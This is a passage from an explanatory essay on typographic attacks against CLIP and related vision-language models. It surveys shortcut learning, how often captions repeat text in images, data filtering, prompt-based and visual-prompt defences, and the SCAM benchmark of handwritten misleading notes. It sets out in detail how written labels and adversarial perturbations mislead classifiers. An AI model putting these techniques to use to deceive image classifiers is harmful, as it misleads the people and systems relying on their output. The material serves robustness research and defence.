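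The labelled apple is different because the photograph contained the evidence that should have corrected the label. It is more like the tube after the experimenter has opened it, when the label no longer excuses someone who can see the pencils and still says that the tube contains Smarties.

The correct answer also depends on the question. "Pencils" correctly answers "What is in this?", but the object is still a Smarties tube. Someone sorting packaging for recycling would be right to call it that both before and after the experimenter opened it.

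### Source tags on photographs of horses

In the cases so far, the text had some connection to what the object was, even when the text was false. Text can also predict the right answer without any such connection.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examines two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of an image statistically. Both did very well on the test pictures, including those of horses. The researchers then traced the classifiers' decisions back to the pixels that contributed to them and displayed the results as heatmaps. For one picture, the neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left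 corner, where a line of text, called a source tag, gave the photograph's origin.

About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. When the researchers cut it out, the older classifier could no longer identify the horse, while the neural network's decision hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training or test data but not in general. Lapuschkin and colleagues compare this one to Clever Hans, a horse that became famous around 1900 for seeming able to count. Hans was responding to unintended signals from the people around him, and he could no longer give the right answers when those signals were absent.

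*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains how the tags got there. The makers of PASCAL VOC used a program to collect pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where the horse pictures in particular often had copyright marks. For years neither the organisers nor the competitors noticed. The test couldn't reveal the problem, because the test pictures came from the same source and had the same tags.

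The tag was good evidence by the same arithmetic as in the previous examples. If it appeared on 20% of the horse pictures and, to invent a figure, on 0.1% of the others, its likelihood ratio was 200 to 1. Within that collection, a classifier that used it was making correct predictions from a real pattern. We can't use this calculation to distinguish a label from a source tag, because it takes the ratio as given and the two differ in what keeps the ratio high.

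The text on a package depends on the contents. If the manufacturer fills the tin with beans instead of peas, it has to change the label. The source tag, by contrast, depended on where the photograph came from, and the same source would have put the same tag on a photograph of a car. The tag's link with horses was an accident of one collection and would not hold in the next.

A single photograph can contain both text that helps identify an object and text unrelated to it. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) examined a network trained on ImageNet that used watermarks in Chinese characters to recognise cartons, because many of the carton pictures in its training data had them. A product name printed on a carton would be good evidence of what was inside, but these watermarks were laid over the photographs and had nothing to do with the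 cartons.

No text is reliable everywhere, and the difference between shop signs and source tags is one of degree. A Starbucks sign can stay up for a week after the café has closed, and the word "cigarettes" can appear on a laundromat. Still, a shop's owners and customers have reasons to keep its sign accurate, while nobody had any reason to keep source tags on horse pictures.

### Stickers copied from the answer key

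Fort's stickers are harder to classify. Unlike a source tag, a sticker saying "frog" names a kind of thing, and every sticker in the main test was correct. *Pixels still beat text* reports that adding the stickers corrected every mistake CLIP had made on the plain CIFAR-10 pictures, including calling a frog a bird.

Fort had taken the names from the answer key, so each picture had the correct answer on it. He concluded from the perfect score that CLIP is very good at reading text in images. The score doesn't show that CLIP had become better at recognising frogs, because the stickers are a shortcut that ordinary photographs of frogs don't have.

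The older classifier learned from PASCAL VOC to rely on source tags, but CLIP already tended to follow labels before Fort tested it on CIFAR-10. Fort gave it no extra training, so it couldn't have learned that these particular stickers were reliable. When Fort put false names on the pictures, the same tendency typically produced wrong answers. It therefore explains both CLIP's high accuracy with true stickers and its low accuracy with false ones.

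Fort also tested whether the true stickers that raised CLIP's accuracy made it harder to fool with adversarial perturbations. These are tiny changes to an image's pixels, almost invisible to a person, that are calculated to push a model towards a chosen wrong answer. They could still easily change CLIP's answer to "automobile" when the picture carried the right name.

When Fort restricted the changes to the sticker itself, however, the same amount of change often failed to produce the chosen answer. In one picture of a bird with another name stuck on it, the altered sticker lost some of its influence and the score for "bird" began to recover. Fort also pasted a "deer" sticker altered in this way onto new pictures. In the two examples he published, the score for "deer" rose slightly, but the object in the picture still scored highest. With its lettering partly spoiled, the sticker had about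 as much influence as the odds calculation would give weak evidence about an object in plain view.

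## What CLIP was trained and tested to do with text

CLIP must have learned to follow labels during its original training. "iPod" can be defended as the answer that this training rewarded only if people usually caption pictures with the words visible in them. In 2021 both sides were guessing about how often captions do this, but researchers have since counted.

### How often captions repeat the words in a picture

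In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran a text-reading program on nearly 2 billion captioned pictures from LAION-2B, a larger relative of LAION-400M. For each picture, they measured the share of distinct words in the caption that the program also found in the picture. For example, in the picture captioned "Best Sheep Trainer Alive Frosted Glass Mug", the program found the first four of the seven words, a share of 57%.

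The program found text in 54.6% of the pictures. In 61% of those, or a third of the whole collection, the caption repeated at least one word. The paper's introduction puts this figure at over 90%, which doesn't match the paper's table. On average, 15.4% of a caption's words appeared in the picture. Counting near matches, which makes up for some of the program's misreadings, raises that to 30.5%. The measure can also overstate the overlap, because a shared "the" or "of" counts as a match.

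In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) sorted 500 image-caption pairs from LAION by hand. In 20.7% of them, only the text in the picture matched the caption, as on many book covers. In another 19.1%, both the text and the visible object matched, as when a wine bottle with "vintage" on it had the caption "vintage wine". In the remaining 60%, reading would not have helped a model match the picture to its caption. Most of these pictures had no text, some had irrelevant text such as a website's name, and a few had nothing to do with their captions. With only 500 pairs, each of these percentages could be off by three or four points.

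*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that OpenAI never released CLIP's own training data, so both studies describe LAION instead. Captions probably repeat text from the picture more often in LAION than in CLIP's training data, because LAION's makers used CLIP to discard poorly matching pairs, and CLIP gives higher scores to captions that repeat text it can read. Lin and colleagues measured this effect by painting over the text in LAION pictures. The average cosine similarity between picture and caption fell from 0.336 to 0.297, but only to 0.326 when they painted over areas chosen without regard to the text.

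They also examined CC12M, whose makers selected pictures by fixed rules, without using CLIP. Text appeared in 37% of those pictures, and only 6.2% of the caption words exactly matched that text. OpenAI assembled its collection before CLIP existed, so its rate may have been closer to CC12M's.

So captions often repeated the text in their images, but "usually" is too strong. The captions that do repeat text only partly support the idea that a labelled apple would be captioned "iPod". Many of Lin and colleagues' examples come from shops and quote the words before naming the object, as in "Flute is my super power Tote Bag" and "Be Mine Wall Clock". A caption in that style would mention both the iPod and the apple. Book covers support the idea better, since their captions often give the title and author without saying that the object is a book.

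### Why matching captions rewards reading

In training, CLIP has to pick the caption for the mug image out of a batch of 32,768. Before it has learned anything, it can do no better than give each caption an equal probability, so the penalty, −log P, is log 32,768, or about 10.4.

Suppose the image encoder learns to recognise mugs, and 30 other captions in the batch also mention one. The model can now rule out everything except those 31 captions. If it divides the probability equally among them, the penalty is

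$$-\log\frac{1}{31} \approx 3.4$$

This is a big improvement, but the model still can't distinguish between the mugs. If the encoder also learns to recognise the printed words, the true caption can get nearly all the probability, because probably no other caption in the batch mentions a sheep trainer. The penalty then falls almost to zero.

An encoder that could read the words but had never learned what a mug looks like would match this picture to its caption about as well as one that had learned both. Once an encoder can read, this picture therefore gives it almost no training signal for recognizing mugs. The object would matter if the same batch also included a tote bag printed with "Best Sheep Trainer Alive", but random sampling will rarely put the two together.

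Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, found a sign of this in models they trained at Apple on about a billion captioned pictures, roughly 40% of which contained text. The models had a lower penalty on ordinary batches than on batches of pictures without text, so the pictures with text were easier to match to their captions.

### Training on pictures without text

If captions that repeat visible words teach CLIP to follow labels, removing those examples should weaken this tendency. Cao and colleagues tested this by training four models of the same design for the same number of steps. They trained one on all 1.1 billion image-caption pairs, one on a random 0.7 billion, one on the 0.7 billion whose images had no detectable text, and one on all the pairs with the text in the images blurred until a person couldn't read it.

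They then made a version of the ImageNet test with a misleading word on each of its 50,000 pictures. Each word named a category that CLIP tended to confuse with the right one, so a picture of a duck might have "goose" printed on it.

| Training pictures | Ordinary ImageNet | With a misleading word |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.1 billion | 68.7% | 35.7% |
| Random 0.7 billion | 68.2% | 35.7% |
| All 1.1 billion, text blurred | 68.3% | 45.8% |
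| 0.7 billion without text | 70.8% | 68.8% |

A misleading word lowered accuracy by 33 points for the model trained on all the data, but by only two points for the model trained on data with text filtered out. The filtered model was also slightly more accurate on ordinary pictures. In a larger version of the experiment, filtering raised accuracy on pictures with misleading words from 41.5% to 74.6% and hardly changed accuracy on ordinary ones.

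Blurring helped much less, possibly because text detectors miss some text. If the detector found only one of two signs in a picture, filtering removed the whole picture, while blurring left the other sign readable.

To separate the effect of text in pictures from the effect of captions that repeat it, Lin and colleagues trained small models on 3 million picture-caption pairs each. A model trained on random pairs scored 20.4% on ImageNet, and one trained on pictures with text that the captions never repeated scored nearly the same, 19.3%. When at least 30% of each caption's words appeared in the picture, accuracy fell to 3.1%. The text did little harm as long as it didn't help the model match the picture to its caption. Some of the drop may be due to the kind of pictures involved, because pictures that contain many of their caption's words are often posters and book covers, which would teach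 a model little about animals even if it couldn't use the text.

All these models learned by matching pictures to captions, so matching alone doesn't make a model follow labels. *Not What You Asked For* reports that SigLIP, which uses a different training formula from CLIP's, is still vulnerable to typographic attacks. Changing the formula while keeping similar captions therefore doesn't seem to stop a model from following labels.

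Cao and colleagues concede that their model, which never learns to read, would overlook the title in a picture of a book, and they recommend a separate program for reading. Lin and colleagues trained one copy of BLIP, a model that can answer questions about pictures, only on pictures with text and another only on pictures without it. They then trained both further on each test's own examples. The copy first trained on pictures with text did better on questions that required reading, getting 19.1% right against 13.7%, but worse on questions about ordinary photographs, getting 68.9% right against 71.2%.

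Maini and colleagues tried to keep useful pictures that contain text. Their method covers the text, uses CLIP to score the altered picture against its caption, and drops the lowest-scoring half of the collection. The picture of the vintage wine should be kept, because the bottle still fits the caption, but a plain book cover should be dropped. Among their 500 hand-sorted pairs, the method removed 95 of the 103 pictures connected to their captions only by text. It was less reliable with pictures like the wine bottle, keeping only 46 of 96.

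In a separate experiment, Maini and colleagues added different kinds of image-caption pairs to a small training set to see how each affected object recognition. They didn't count reading as a benefit. Pictures that matched their captions only through their text harmed object recognition about as much as pictures with the wrong captions. Pictures like the vintage wine helped about as much as pictures with no text.

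### Tests that required reading

OpenAI's original evaluation of CLIP included tests that a model could pass only by reading. For one of them, Rendered SST-2, the researchers turned sentences from film reviews into images of black text on a white background. The model had to say whether each review was favourable. The images contained nothing but the sentences, so a model that ignored the text could only guess.

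*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that CLIP's zero-shot classification of sentences shown as images was 67.9% accurate, where guessing would get about half right. A linear probe trained on CLIP's image features got 80.5%, and the best probe on any of the 56 other models compared got 59.0%. CLIP clearly could read, though it was far behind the best language systems of the time, which received the sentences as text and scored 97.5%. It also identified 90.0% of the words in a set of cropped photographs, but only 51.0% of house numbers photographed from the street.

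These results partly support the defence. OpenAI presented reading as one of CLIP's accomplishments, so it would be odd to call the ability itself a defect.

But OpenAI also worded the candidates differently for different tasks. In the reading tests, putting the candidate word or number in quotation marks improved the results. For ordinary object tests, the default was "A photo of a {label}.", which raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points. The researchers chose it partly because it helps specify that the phrase is about the content of the image. They already had separate wordings for identifying the text in a picture and the object it showed. If CLIP goes by the text when given the object wording, it fails by their own intentions, although it may have had little chance to learn what the quotation marks meant.

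### Tests that counted drawings as objects

Some of the tests in the same evaluation accepted a wide range of things as examples of an object. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R (the R stands for renditions), which has 30,000 pictures of paintings, toys, tattoos, embroidery and other representations of things from 200 ImageNet categories. In this dataset, a cartoon of a lighthouse counts as a lighthouse. The researchers searched Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", paid workers to pick out the real matches, and had graduate students check the labels.

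*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) had already introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a set of pictures that look like hand-drawn sketches and are labeled with ImageNet's categories, so the correct label for a sketch of a banana is "banana".

CLIP did very well on both by the standards of 2021. The table compares it with a version of EfficientNet, one of the strongest conventional classifiers of the time.

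| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.2% | 88.9% | 60.2% |
| CLIP with a linear probe | 85.4% | 84.2% | 57.4% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 88.3% | 74.7% | 47.6% |

CLIP scores higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet partly because ImageNet-R has fewer categories, chosen to avoid very fine distinctions. The second row shows that training a probe on ImageNet's photographs made CLIP better at photographs and worse at drawings, toys and tattoos.

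The usual wording of the candidates also allows for such pictures. For ImageNet, OpenAI wrote 80 templates and averaged the resulting text vectors for each category, which added another 3.5 points of accuracy over using a single phrase. A copy of the list on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, includes "a drawing of a {}", "graffiti of a {}" and "a tattoo of a {}". The vector for "banana" is therefore an average over photographed, drawn, sprayed and tattooed bananas, but none of the templates describes a picture of the written word.

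### A drawn banana and the word "banana"

ImageNet-Sketch accepts "banana" as the correct label for a drawing of a banana. If the right answer were strictly what the object is, it would be "drawing" or "paper". One might ask why "banana" shouldn't also be a correct label for the written word, since the word, like the drawing, represents the fruit without being one.

One view is that counting the written word as a wrong answer is only a convention. The original ImageNet instructions told workers to collect photographs, not paintings or drawings. Hendrycks and colleagues quote those instructions and say that they "do the opposite" for their own benchmark. The same cartoon of a lighthouse was therefore unsuitable for ImageNet and a correct example for their benchmark. Someone could make a third benchmark that counted the written word as the correct answer, and a model that read the word would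 do very well on it.

The reply is that a drawing, unlike a word, shows how the thing looks. A person who has seen bananas but knows no English can recognise one in a sketch, but can't tell that the written word "banana" refers to the fruit. If English speakers swapped the words "banana" and "apple", labels using those words would change meaning, but drawings of the fruits wouldn't. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research in which people recognised scenes from line drawings as quickly and accurately as from photographs. Some other primates can also recognise shapes in line drawings, presumably without having learned a convention for it.

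ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch were built to test whether classifiers could recognise objects without their usual colours and textures. Sketches were a good choice for this because they keep an object's shape, whereas a written word would test something else.

Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim that, for the categories usually of interest, the large-scale structure of an image determines which category applies. They accept that other clues can help predict the category. For example, sea turtles mostly appear in photographs of the sea and tortoises in photographs of land, but a tortoise in the sea is still a tortoise. By the same reasoning, an apple with a note on it is still an apple. The claim holds better for fruit and reptiles than for medicine cartons that differ only in their print.

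The line between looks and words isn't always sharp, either. Lin and colleagues point out that brand logos and slogans are partly text, so a faithful drawing of a Starbucks sign would have to include the word "Starbucks". The differences between drawings and words described in the reply also don't prove that resemblance should be what counts. Someone collecting pictures of bananas for a children's book would accept a drawing and reject the word, while someone who wants something to eat would reject both.

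The convention argument is right that a benchmark's makers decide what counts as correct, but it gives little support for classifying the labelled apple as an "iPod". Even ImageNet-R, which includes toys and tattoos, counts things that look like the named object, and the fruit looks like an apple. For "iPod" to be correct, the answer key would have to put the name on the note ahead of the fruit's appearance, which none of these object tests did.

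### What training can't settle

Suppose two of the models from Apple's experiment are given the same picture of a duck with "goose" printed on it, and the same list of names. The model trained on all the pictures may well label it "goose", while the one trained without pictures containing text is more likely to label it "duck". If doing what its training rewarded were enough to make a model's answer correct, both answers would be correct, and the right name for the bird would depend on which pictures a researcher had left out of the training data.

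The same defence would cover the older classifier that called a Ferrari a horse because of a source tag, since its training had rewarded it for using the tag. Few people would therefore call "horse" a good answer. The defence seems more persuasive for CLIP mainly because reading is a useful skill, unlike spotting source tags.

The training argument has held up well as an explanation. It correctly predicts that a model will follow labels less if it learns from pictures without them, and people who want a different model can use it to decide what to change. But it refers only to captions and penalties, so it is the same whether a user wants to search for album covers by title, which requires a model that reads, or to sort fruit, which requires one that isn't distracted by a note. Someone who builds a fruit sorter around CLIP has chosen a model that OpenAI trained for a different task. If a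 note makes the sorter put an apple in the wrong place, that may be more the builder's fault than the model's, but it is still a sorting error.

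## A photograph with several correct answers

The apple is not an iPod and the duck is not a goose, so in those cases the object seems to determine which answer is wrong. Menon and colleagues start with a photograph where it can't. A building fills most of the picture, the action in it is standing, and the word "note" is visible, so "building", "stand" and "note" are each a correct answer to some question. Given only those three options, CLIP chose "stand".

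A person given the same three words would first want to know the question. CLIP has no way to find out, but it still scores one of the words highest. Task bias is a model's tendency to answer one of several possible questions about an image when nobody has specified which.

### Which true answer CLIP prefers

To measure this bias, Menon and colleagues needed many photographs with two correct labels each. They used Open Images, a public collection of about 9 million photographs. People had drawn boxes around the objects in many of them, and a separate project had labelled the writing. The researchers labelled each photograph with the object that had the largest box, and replaced words such as "man" and "girl" with "person". This gave them 175,335 photographs with both an object label and a text label. They made similar sets that paired actions with text and actions with objects.

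The test gives CLIP both correct answers and records which one its image vector is closer to. On the tenth of the photographs that the researchers had set aside for testing, CLIP chose the object 50.28% of the time and the text 49.72%.

An even split could mean that CLIP is indifferent between the two answers on every picture, or that its strong preferences cancel out. The researchers plotted the scores for individual pictures and found most of them near one extreme or the other. Some of the preferences were odd, such as favouring a scrap of text in a picture dominated by something else, or a small object over an obvious action.

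If the plotted scores went through CLIP's usual softmax, they exaggerate how strong these preferences are, since a 0.03 difference between two cosine similarities becomes a 95% to 5% split. But the scaling doesn't change which answer scores highest, so it can't explain the odd choices.

The researchers call the direction of the bias unpredictable, which is a little too strong. They trained several programs to predict whether CLIP would match a photograph to its object or its text. Always guessing the more common result was right 54.9% of the time, compared with 61.4% for a network given the photograph and 71.7% for one given CLIP's image vector. None of these programs received the two candidate words, which also affect CLIP's choice. Still, someone looking at a photograph would have trouble guessing whether CLIP would choose the object or the text.

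The two answers also may not have been equally correct. In the test that produced the even split, both had the same wording, so the choice for the first photograph would be between "This is a photo of a building" and "This is a photo of a note". The second statement is false in ordinary English, as is "a photo of an iPod" for the labelled apple. The wording should have favoured the object, but CLIP chose it barely more than half the time.

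### Typographic attacks as ambiguity attacks

Menon and colleagues apply the same idea to the labelled apple. A user who offers "Granny Smith" and "iPod" as candidates wants to know what the object is. Once the note is in the photograph, "iPod" is the correct answer to a different question, which is what the note says. CLIP is given neither question, so an attacker only has to make it favor the answer to the unintended one. The researchers call this an ambiguity attack and regard typographic attacks as one type.

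Other types of mistake don't require writing in the picture. In one example, the user wants to know what somebody is doing, but CLIP names an object in the picture. An advantage of the theory is that it explains the iPod case and mistakes like "swing" in the same way.

The obvious precaution is to keep answers to different questions off the same list. That is hard to do for a long list, as "swing" on ImageNet's list shows. It also doesn't help when someone writes on the object, because any name on the list can then become an answer to the question of what the text says.

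Menon and colleagues also worry about a problem that a better list would not fix. If the image encoder concentrates on whatever answers one question, its vector may leave out what the user needs for another.

### What rewording the names can change

Because CLIP computes the image vector from the photograph alone, Menon and colleagues conclude that rewording the candidates can't easily overcome the bias.

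Whether it can depends on what the image vector contains. Suppose that only four directions matter: a visible apple, the written word "apple", a visible iPod and the written word "iPod". (The numbers are invented, and the rest of each vector's length lies in directions that don't affect the comparison.) The vector for the labelled apple might be

$$v = (0.5,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.7)$$

Let the ordinary candidates give equal weight to the thing and the word, so that "apple" is (0.6, 0.6, 0, 0) and "iPod" is (0, 0, 0.6, 0.6). The cosines are then

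$$0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30 \ \text{for "apple"}, \qquad 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42 \ \text{for "iPod"}$$

and "iPod" wins. Now suppose that better wording shifts the weight towards the thing, giving (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.8, 0.2). The cosines become 0.40 for "apple" and 0.14 for "iPod", so "apple" wins, even though v hasn't changed. But if the encoder had dropped the fruit and produced (0, 0, 0, 0.7), "apple" would score zero with either wording and "iPod" would win both times.

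Menon and colleagues put "This is a photo of text which reads" before every candidate when they wanted the text, "This is a photo of someone who is" when they wanted the action, and "This is a photo of a" when they wanted the object. They then measured how much more often CLIP gave the intended answer than it did with the bare words.

| Pair of questions | Change when aiming for the first | Change when aiming for the second |
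|---|---|---|
| Text or action | +14.7% | +7.28% |
| Object or text | −9.22% | +11% |
| Object or action | −37.5% | +29.6% |

The prefixes for text and actions helped, but the one for objects made CLIP choose the object less often. That prefix was the least explicit of the three, with no mention of objects and no instruction to disregard writing, so its failure is weak evidence of how well a better prefix would work.

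*Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* shows that a better prefix can be learned. The prefix is a single artificial word, which the researchers trained on pairs of pictures with and without a misleading label. It raised accuracy on real photographs of mislabelled objects by 17.7 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than a point. The image encoder was unchanged, so many of the image vectors must already have contained enough information to name the object.

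Longer descriptions can also work. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, printed the name of a random wrong category on each of 500 ImageNet pictures. They first gave CLIP two descriptions to choose from, "an image of" the right object and "an image of" the wrong one. Then they added two that mentioned the writing. For a picture of a cat with "dog" printed on it, these would be "an image of a cat with a word dog written on top of it" and "an image of a dog with a word dog written on top of it". Adding them raised accuracy by 30% for a smaller version of CLIP and 58% for a larger one.

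Cheng and colleagues conclude that CLIP isn't flawed and that its image encoder extracts complete information. Their experiment is good evidence that information about the object often survives, but the task was easier than a user's would be. Somebody had to know the printed word beforehand, as with the longer candidates for the labelled apple, and each picture also had only one wrong object to rule out.

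### Changing the picture to indicate the question

Menon and colleagues preferred to change the image vector itself. They left CLIP's own parameters unchanged and trained a "visual prompt", a small set of numbers that goes into the image encoder along with the photograph. One version replaces the edge of the picture with a border of trained pixels, one or five pixels wide. Another adds a single trained vector to the set of vectors that represent patches of the picture.

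Each question has its own prompt, which is the same for every photograph. To train the object prompt, the researchers gave CLIP the two true answers for a picture and adjusted the prompt so that the object answer scored higher. For the text prompt, they made the text answer score higher instead. All the candidate answers began with "This is a photo of a", so training couldn't succeed by making the prompt favor a particular phrase.

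The table gives the percentage of test pictures on which CLIP chose the intended answer. Below the top row, the two figures for a pair come from two separate prompts, so they don't add up to 100.

| Prompt | Object / text | Object / action | Action / text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.28 / 49.72 | 48.68 / 51.32 | 43.70 / 56.30 |
| One-pixel border | 92.04 / 82.94 | 67.55 / 56.25 | 80.87 / 98.04 |
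| Five-pixel border | 97.67 / 95.20 | 81.13 / 96.15 | 97.59 / 98.04 |
| Added vector | 99.46 / 99.15 | 100.00 / 100.00 | 100.00 / 100.00 |

With the added vector, CLIP chose the object on 99.46% of the pictures when the researchers wanted the object, and the text on 99.15% when they wanted the text. Adding the vector takes very little compute and, unlike a method that suppresses reading altogether, lets the user ask for either.

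These scores measure whether CLIP chooses the right kind of answer, which is easier than naming the object. The object labels come from a fixed vocabulary of things such as people and cars, while signs can say almost anything. A prompt could therefore score well by making CLIP favour words that sound like object names for every picture, without helping it recognise the objects.

A second experiment suggests that something like this happened. The researchers gave CLIP the full list of Open Images object categories and measured how often it picked the right one. Accuracy was 20.5% without a prompt, 37.3% with the one-pixel border, 20.8% with the five-pixel border and 27.5% with the added vector. The five-pixel border had made CLIP choose the object over the text on nearly 98% of pictures, yet it barely raised accuracy on the full list. Menon and colleagues suspect that the wider border makes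 the picture too unlike the ones CLIP trained on.

The prompts responded to the content of the pictures. When the researchers tried them on the photograph of the labelled apple, a kind of picture neither had been trained on, the text prompt drew more of the encoder's attention to the note and the object prompt drew more to the things around it. But a map of attention only shows which parts of the picture influenced the vector, so "iPod" might still outscore "Granny Smith".

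### Putting the instruction into the image encoder

A visual prompt works only for the question it was trained on, so a user with a new question needs a new prompt. Mao, Lin and Chu (2026), in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*, describe a system from Google, LIVE, that takes the question in words. The text encoder turns the question into a vector, a small added layer converts it into a form the image encoder can use, and the image encoder processes it together with the patches of the photograph. In symbols, the image vector changes from

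$$v = E(x) \qquad \text{to} \qquad v_q = E(x, q)$$

where x is the photograph and q is the question. The answer is still the candidate whose text vector is closest.

The researchers further trained the image encoders of SigLIP and SigLIP 2 on about 16.4 million combinations of picture, question and answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a chat-style vision model, wrote the questions and answers for ImageNet's training pictures.

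It matters where the question enters. A simpler method adds the question's vector q to the finished image vector. The score of candidate k is then proportional to

$$(v+q)\cdot t_k = v\cdot t_k + q\cdot t_k$$

The last term doesn't contain the photograph, so the question gives each candidate a bonus that is the same for every picture. That bonus can favour some types of answer but can't bring out a detail of this image. On questions from GQA, a standard test of visual question answering, this method raised the accuracy of a large SigLIP 2 model from 16.4% to 19.6%, while LIVE reached 68.2%. Training on questions and answers could account for some of that gain, but when Mao and colleagues trained a smaller version with "Caption the image" in place of the specific questions, it scored 13.1%, compared with 67.4% for the version given the specific questions.

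Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Visual Representations*, found much the same with small objects. They digitally added things such as a fruit bowl to photographs of kitchens and other scenes, and tested whether an encoder could match pictures containing the same thing. DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, scored 43.7%. It scored 96.0% when trained connections fed a description of the object into its layers, and 93.3% when similar connections added the description only after the last layer. The last layer had therefore kept a good deal of information about the small objects, although the encoder's usual summary of the picture didn't make it prominent.

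Mao and colleagues put a sticker naming a wrong category in the middle of ImageNet pictures and asked LIVE, "Ignoring text, what is the object?" LIVE named the object in 51.48% of the pictures, and SigLIP 2, which received no instruction, named it in 48.31%. In another test, they printed a wrong category name on the pictures and counted that name as the correct answer. LIVE scored 38.99% and SigLIP 2 scored 10.48%.

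The reading result is good evidence that the instruction can change what the image vector emphasises, since the pictures show one thing and the correct answer names another. SigLIP 2 had no instruction to read, so the result isn't good evidence that LIVE reads better. LIVE still failed to pick the printed name on 61% of the pictures.

The gain of about three points on the object question is harder to interpret, because LIVE is worse at classifying ordinary pictures than the model it came from. A LIVE model of the same size got 49.32% of ordinary ImageNet pictures right with no instruction, and 68.18% with "Classify the main object", the best wording the researchers found. The original CLIP got 76.2%, and *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that its model beats comparable open models on this test. So the stickers probably lowered SigLIP 2's score by well over 25 points, while LIVE's score with stickers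 is about 17 points below its best on clean pictures. Stickers may therefore affect LIVE less than the small gain suggests.

It is unclear how much of that resistance comes from the words "Ignoring text", because the comparison is between two models, not between the same model with and without the instruction. The wording may not have been ideal either. Mao and colleagues warn that the text encoder may handle negation badly, and an instruction to ignore text still mentions text. When they gave LIVE the labelled apple with an instruction to find "the fruit", its attention concentrated on the apple.

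### Was CLIP really uninformed?

According to the ambiguity argument, it was unclear which question CLIP was supposed to answer. One could object that the list of names made this clear. ImageNet's thousand categories are nearly all kinds of object, so a person given that list with a photograph would realise that the question was about the object and wouldn't answer "iPod" just because the word was on a note.

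But CLIP compares the image with each name separately, so it can't use the rest of the list as a hint about what the user is asking, as a person could. If the user replaced every name except "iPod" and "Granny Smith" with verbs, the cosines for those two would be exactly the same.

The template is different, because the text encoder does process its words. "A photo of a iPod" is a poor prompt for reading a note, and OpenAI had found that quotation marks worked better for reading tests. So CLIP did receive some information about the question, but the even split between objects and text suggests that it made little use of that information. This would be unsurprising if distinguishing a picture of an object from a picture of its name seldom helped in training.

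The ambiguity argument is therefore mostly right about what CLIP could recognise, but less convincing as a defence of its answer. In the photograph of the building, each of the three words correctly describes something, and nobody has said which is wanted. With the apple, the user had a definite question and "iPod" is the wrong answer to it, although the part of the request that reached the model was ambiguous.

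The argument also does not cover attacks like the one with "meow", because "Siamese cat" is a wrong answer to both the object question and the text question.

SigLIP 2's results support the same conclusion. It named the object on 48.31% of the pictures with stickers and the printed word on 10.48% of the pictures in the reading test. If the two sets of pictures are comparable, about 41% of its answers were neither. Probably only some of these were ordinary mistakes, since SigLIP 2 makes far fewer mistakes on clean pictures. In the other cases, the sticker seems to have kept the model from naming the object without making it name the printed word instead.

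Stating the question clearly probably didn't remove all of the sticker's influence on LIVE, which suggests that ambiguity isn't the whole problem. Even with a clear instruction, LIVE named the wrong thing on nearly half the pictures. Its weakness on ordinary pictures explains many of those errors, and misinterpreting the instruction may explain others. But its best score on clean pictures was still about 17 points higher.

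## A clock beside a note saying "taxi": how a benchmark fixes the right answer

A photograph shows a clock next to a sticky note with "taxi" written on it. A person describing the photograph might well mention both, but in a benchmark the only correct answer is "clock", and a model that answers "taxi" loses a point. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) built a test from 1,162 photographs of this kind in *SCAM*, short for Subtle Character Attacks on Multimodal Models.

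### The photographs and the question

Nine people took the photographs with nine smartphones, in homes, shops and streets. Each photograph shows an object and one sticky note with an unrelated English word or phrase handwritten on it. There are 660 object labels, such as "alarm clock" and "zucchini", and 206 attack words, most commonly "knife" and "truck".

The researchers made two more versions of every picture. In one, they painted over the word in the colour of the note, leaving the note blank. In the other, they put the word back digitally in a standard font. If a model gets the covered version right and the original wrong, the writing almost certainly changed the model's answer. This comparison is a good way to find out what changed the answer, but it can't establish whether the new answer is a mistake.

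CLIP-type models choose between the object's name and the attack word by the usual zero-shot method, without being given a question. Chat-style models receive the question "What entity is depicted in the image?", the two options in random order, and an instruction to reply with only the letter. Guessing would score 50% on either test.

### What the models scored

Goh and colleagues tested a version of CLIP called RN50-x4 on the labelled apple. This model chose the object in 98.2% of the pictures when the writing was covered, but in only 32.9% when it was visible. With the writing visible, it chose the word on the note about twice as often as the object.

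Across 99 CLIP-type models, accuracy fell by an average of about 26 percentage points with handwritten notes and 36 with digital text, which is presumably easier to read. Thirteen of the models learned from far fewer examples, and their accuracy changed by less than two points when the word was visible. Without them, the average fall with handwriting would be about 30 points. The notes probably have little effect on these thirteen because they never learned to read. Six of them chose the right object only about three-quarters of the time even when the word was covered.

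Training data made a large difference. The models in the next table all use the ViT-B-16 design and scored between 97% and 99% with the writing covered. CommonPool is a large collection of captioned web images.

| Training data | Accuracy with the word visible |
|---|---|
| CommonPool, pairs whose captions overlap with ImageNet's category names | 91.8% |
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 88.7% |
| CommonPool, pairs that CLIP scored as good matches | 71.2% |
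| LAION-2B | 69.2% |
| OpenAI's own collection | 39.7% |

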